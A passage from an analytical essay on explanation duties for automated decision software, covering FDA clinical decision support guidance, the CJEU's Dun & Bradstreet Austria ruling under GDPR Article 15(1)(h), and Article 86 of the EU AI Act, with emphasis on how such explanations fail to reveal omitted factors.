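The fourth condition concerns justification. The FDA recommends that the developer state in plain language the software's intended use and patients, the information it needs, and the logic and data behind it. The developer should also describe the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts it used and point out "knowns/unknowns", such as missing or unexpected values.

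Ruth's original tool could meet this condition fairly easily. Her doctor could see its inputs, find the studies behind it, and notice that it doesn't take radiotherapy into account. The neural network that read her whole record would be less likely to meet it, because the doctor could not find out whether or how her radiotherapy had affected the result. The FDA also considers the condition unmet when a decision is too urgent for the professional to review the basis for the advice properly, as would seem to be the case with many sepsis alerts.

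The recommendation about unknowns comes close to a duty to reveal omissions, but it is aimed at gaps in the expected inputs. The tool can flag a missing cholesterol reading if it needs one, but not a missing radiotherapy record if its developers never included radiotherapy as an input. The developers could list such factors in the labelling, though the guidance does not require proof that the list is complete.

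The exemption therefore concerns how the software explains its recommendation, and leaves the doctor to apply it. It also depends on what the software is intended for, not on how a busy doctor uses it. A doctor can have all the information needed to review a recommendation and still follow a wrong one, as the trial by Qazi and colleagues suggests. If software falls outside the exemption and the FDA regulates it as a device, the agency may examine evidence of its safety and effectiveness for its intended use, but that review does not cover each later recommendation.

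### Explanations for the person concerned

European Union law leaves some of the checking to the person affected by a decision. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

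A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result, and the dispute eventually came to the Court.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claimed that the information included trade secrets, it would have to give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the competing interests.

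Suppose an applicant learns that the system would have accepted her if it had not counted an unpaid debt. She may know that she has paid the debt, or that it belongs to someone with the same name. The explanation lets her challenge the result with a fact the company did not have. The Court described the purpose of the right as helping people express their views and contest automated decisions.

However, the explanation covers only the data the system used. A statement that a higher income would have changed the result does not tell the applicant that the system had no variable for something else that mattered, so she has to notice the omission herself. The ruling therefore sets a standard for explaining the decision in one case, but does not require the company to prove that the decision was correct or that its list of factors was complete.

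Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, which can apply even when someone other than the AI system makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

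This is also a test of the explanation. The Act separately requires developers of high-risk systems to use training data that are sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. A dataset can meet that requirement without containing the fact that matters for a particular person.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 covers only systems that count as high-risk under Annex III, so it probably has little practical effect before then. Even afterwards, it may not help a patient like Ruth. Annex III includes emergency triage systems, but AI that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under a different part of the Act. Article 86 does not extend to that part, whose duties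 now start on 2 August 2028.
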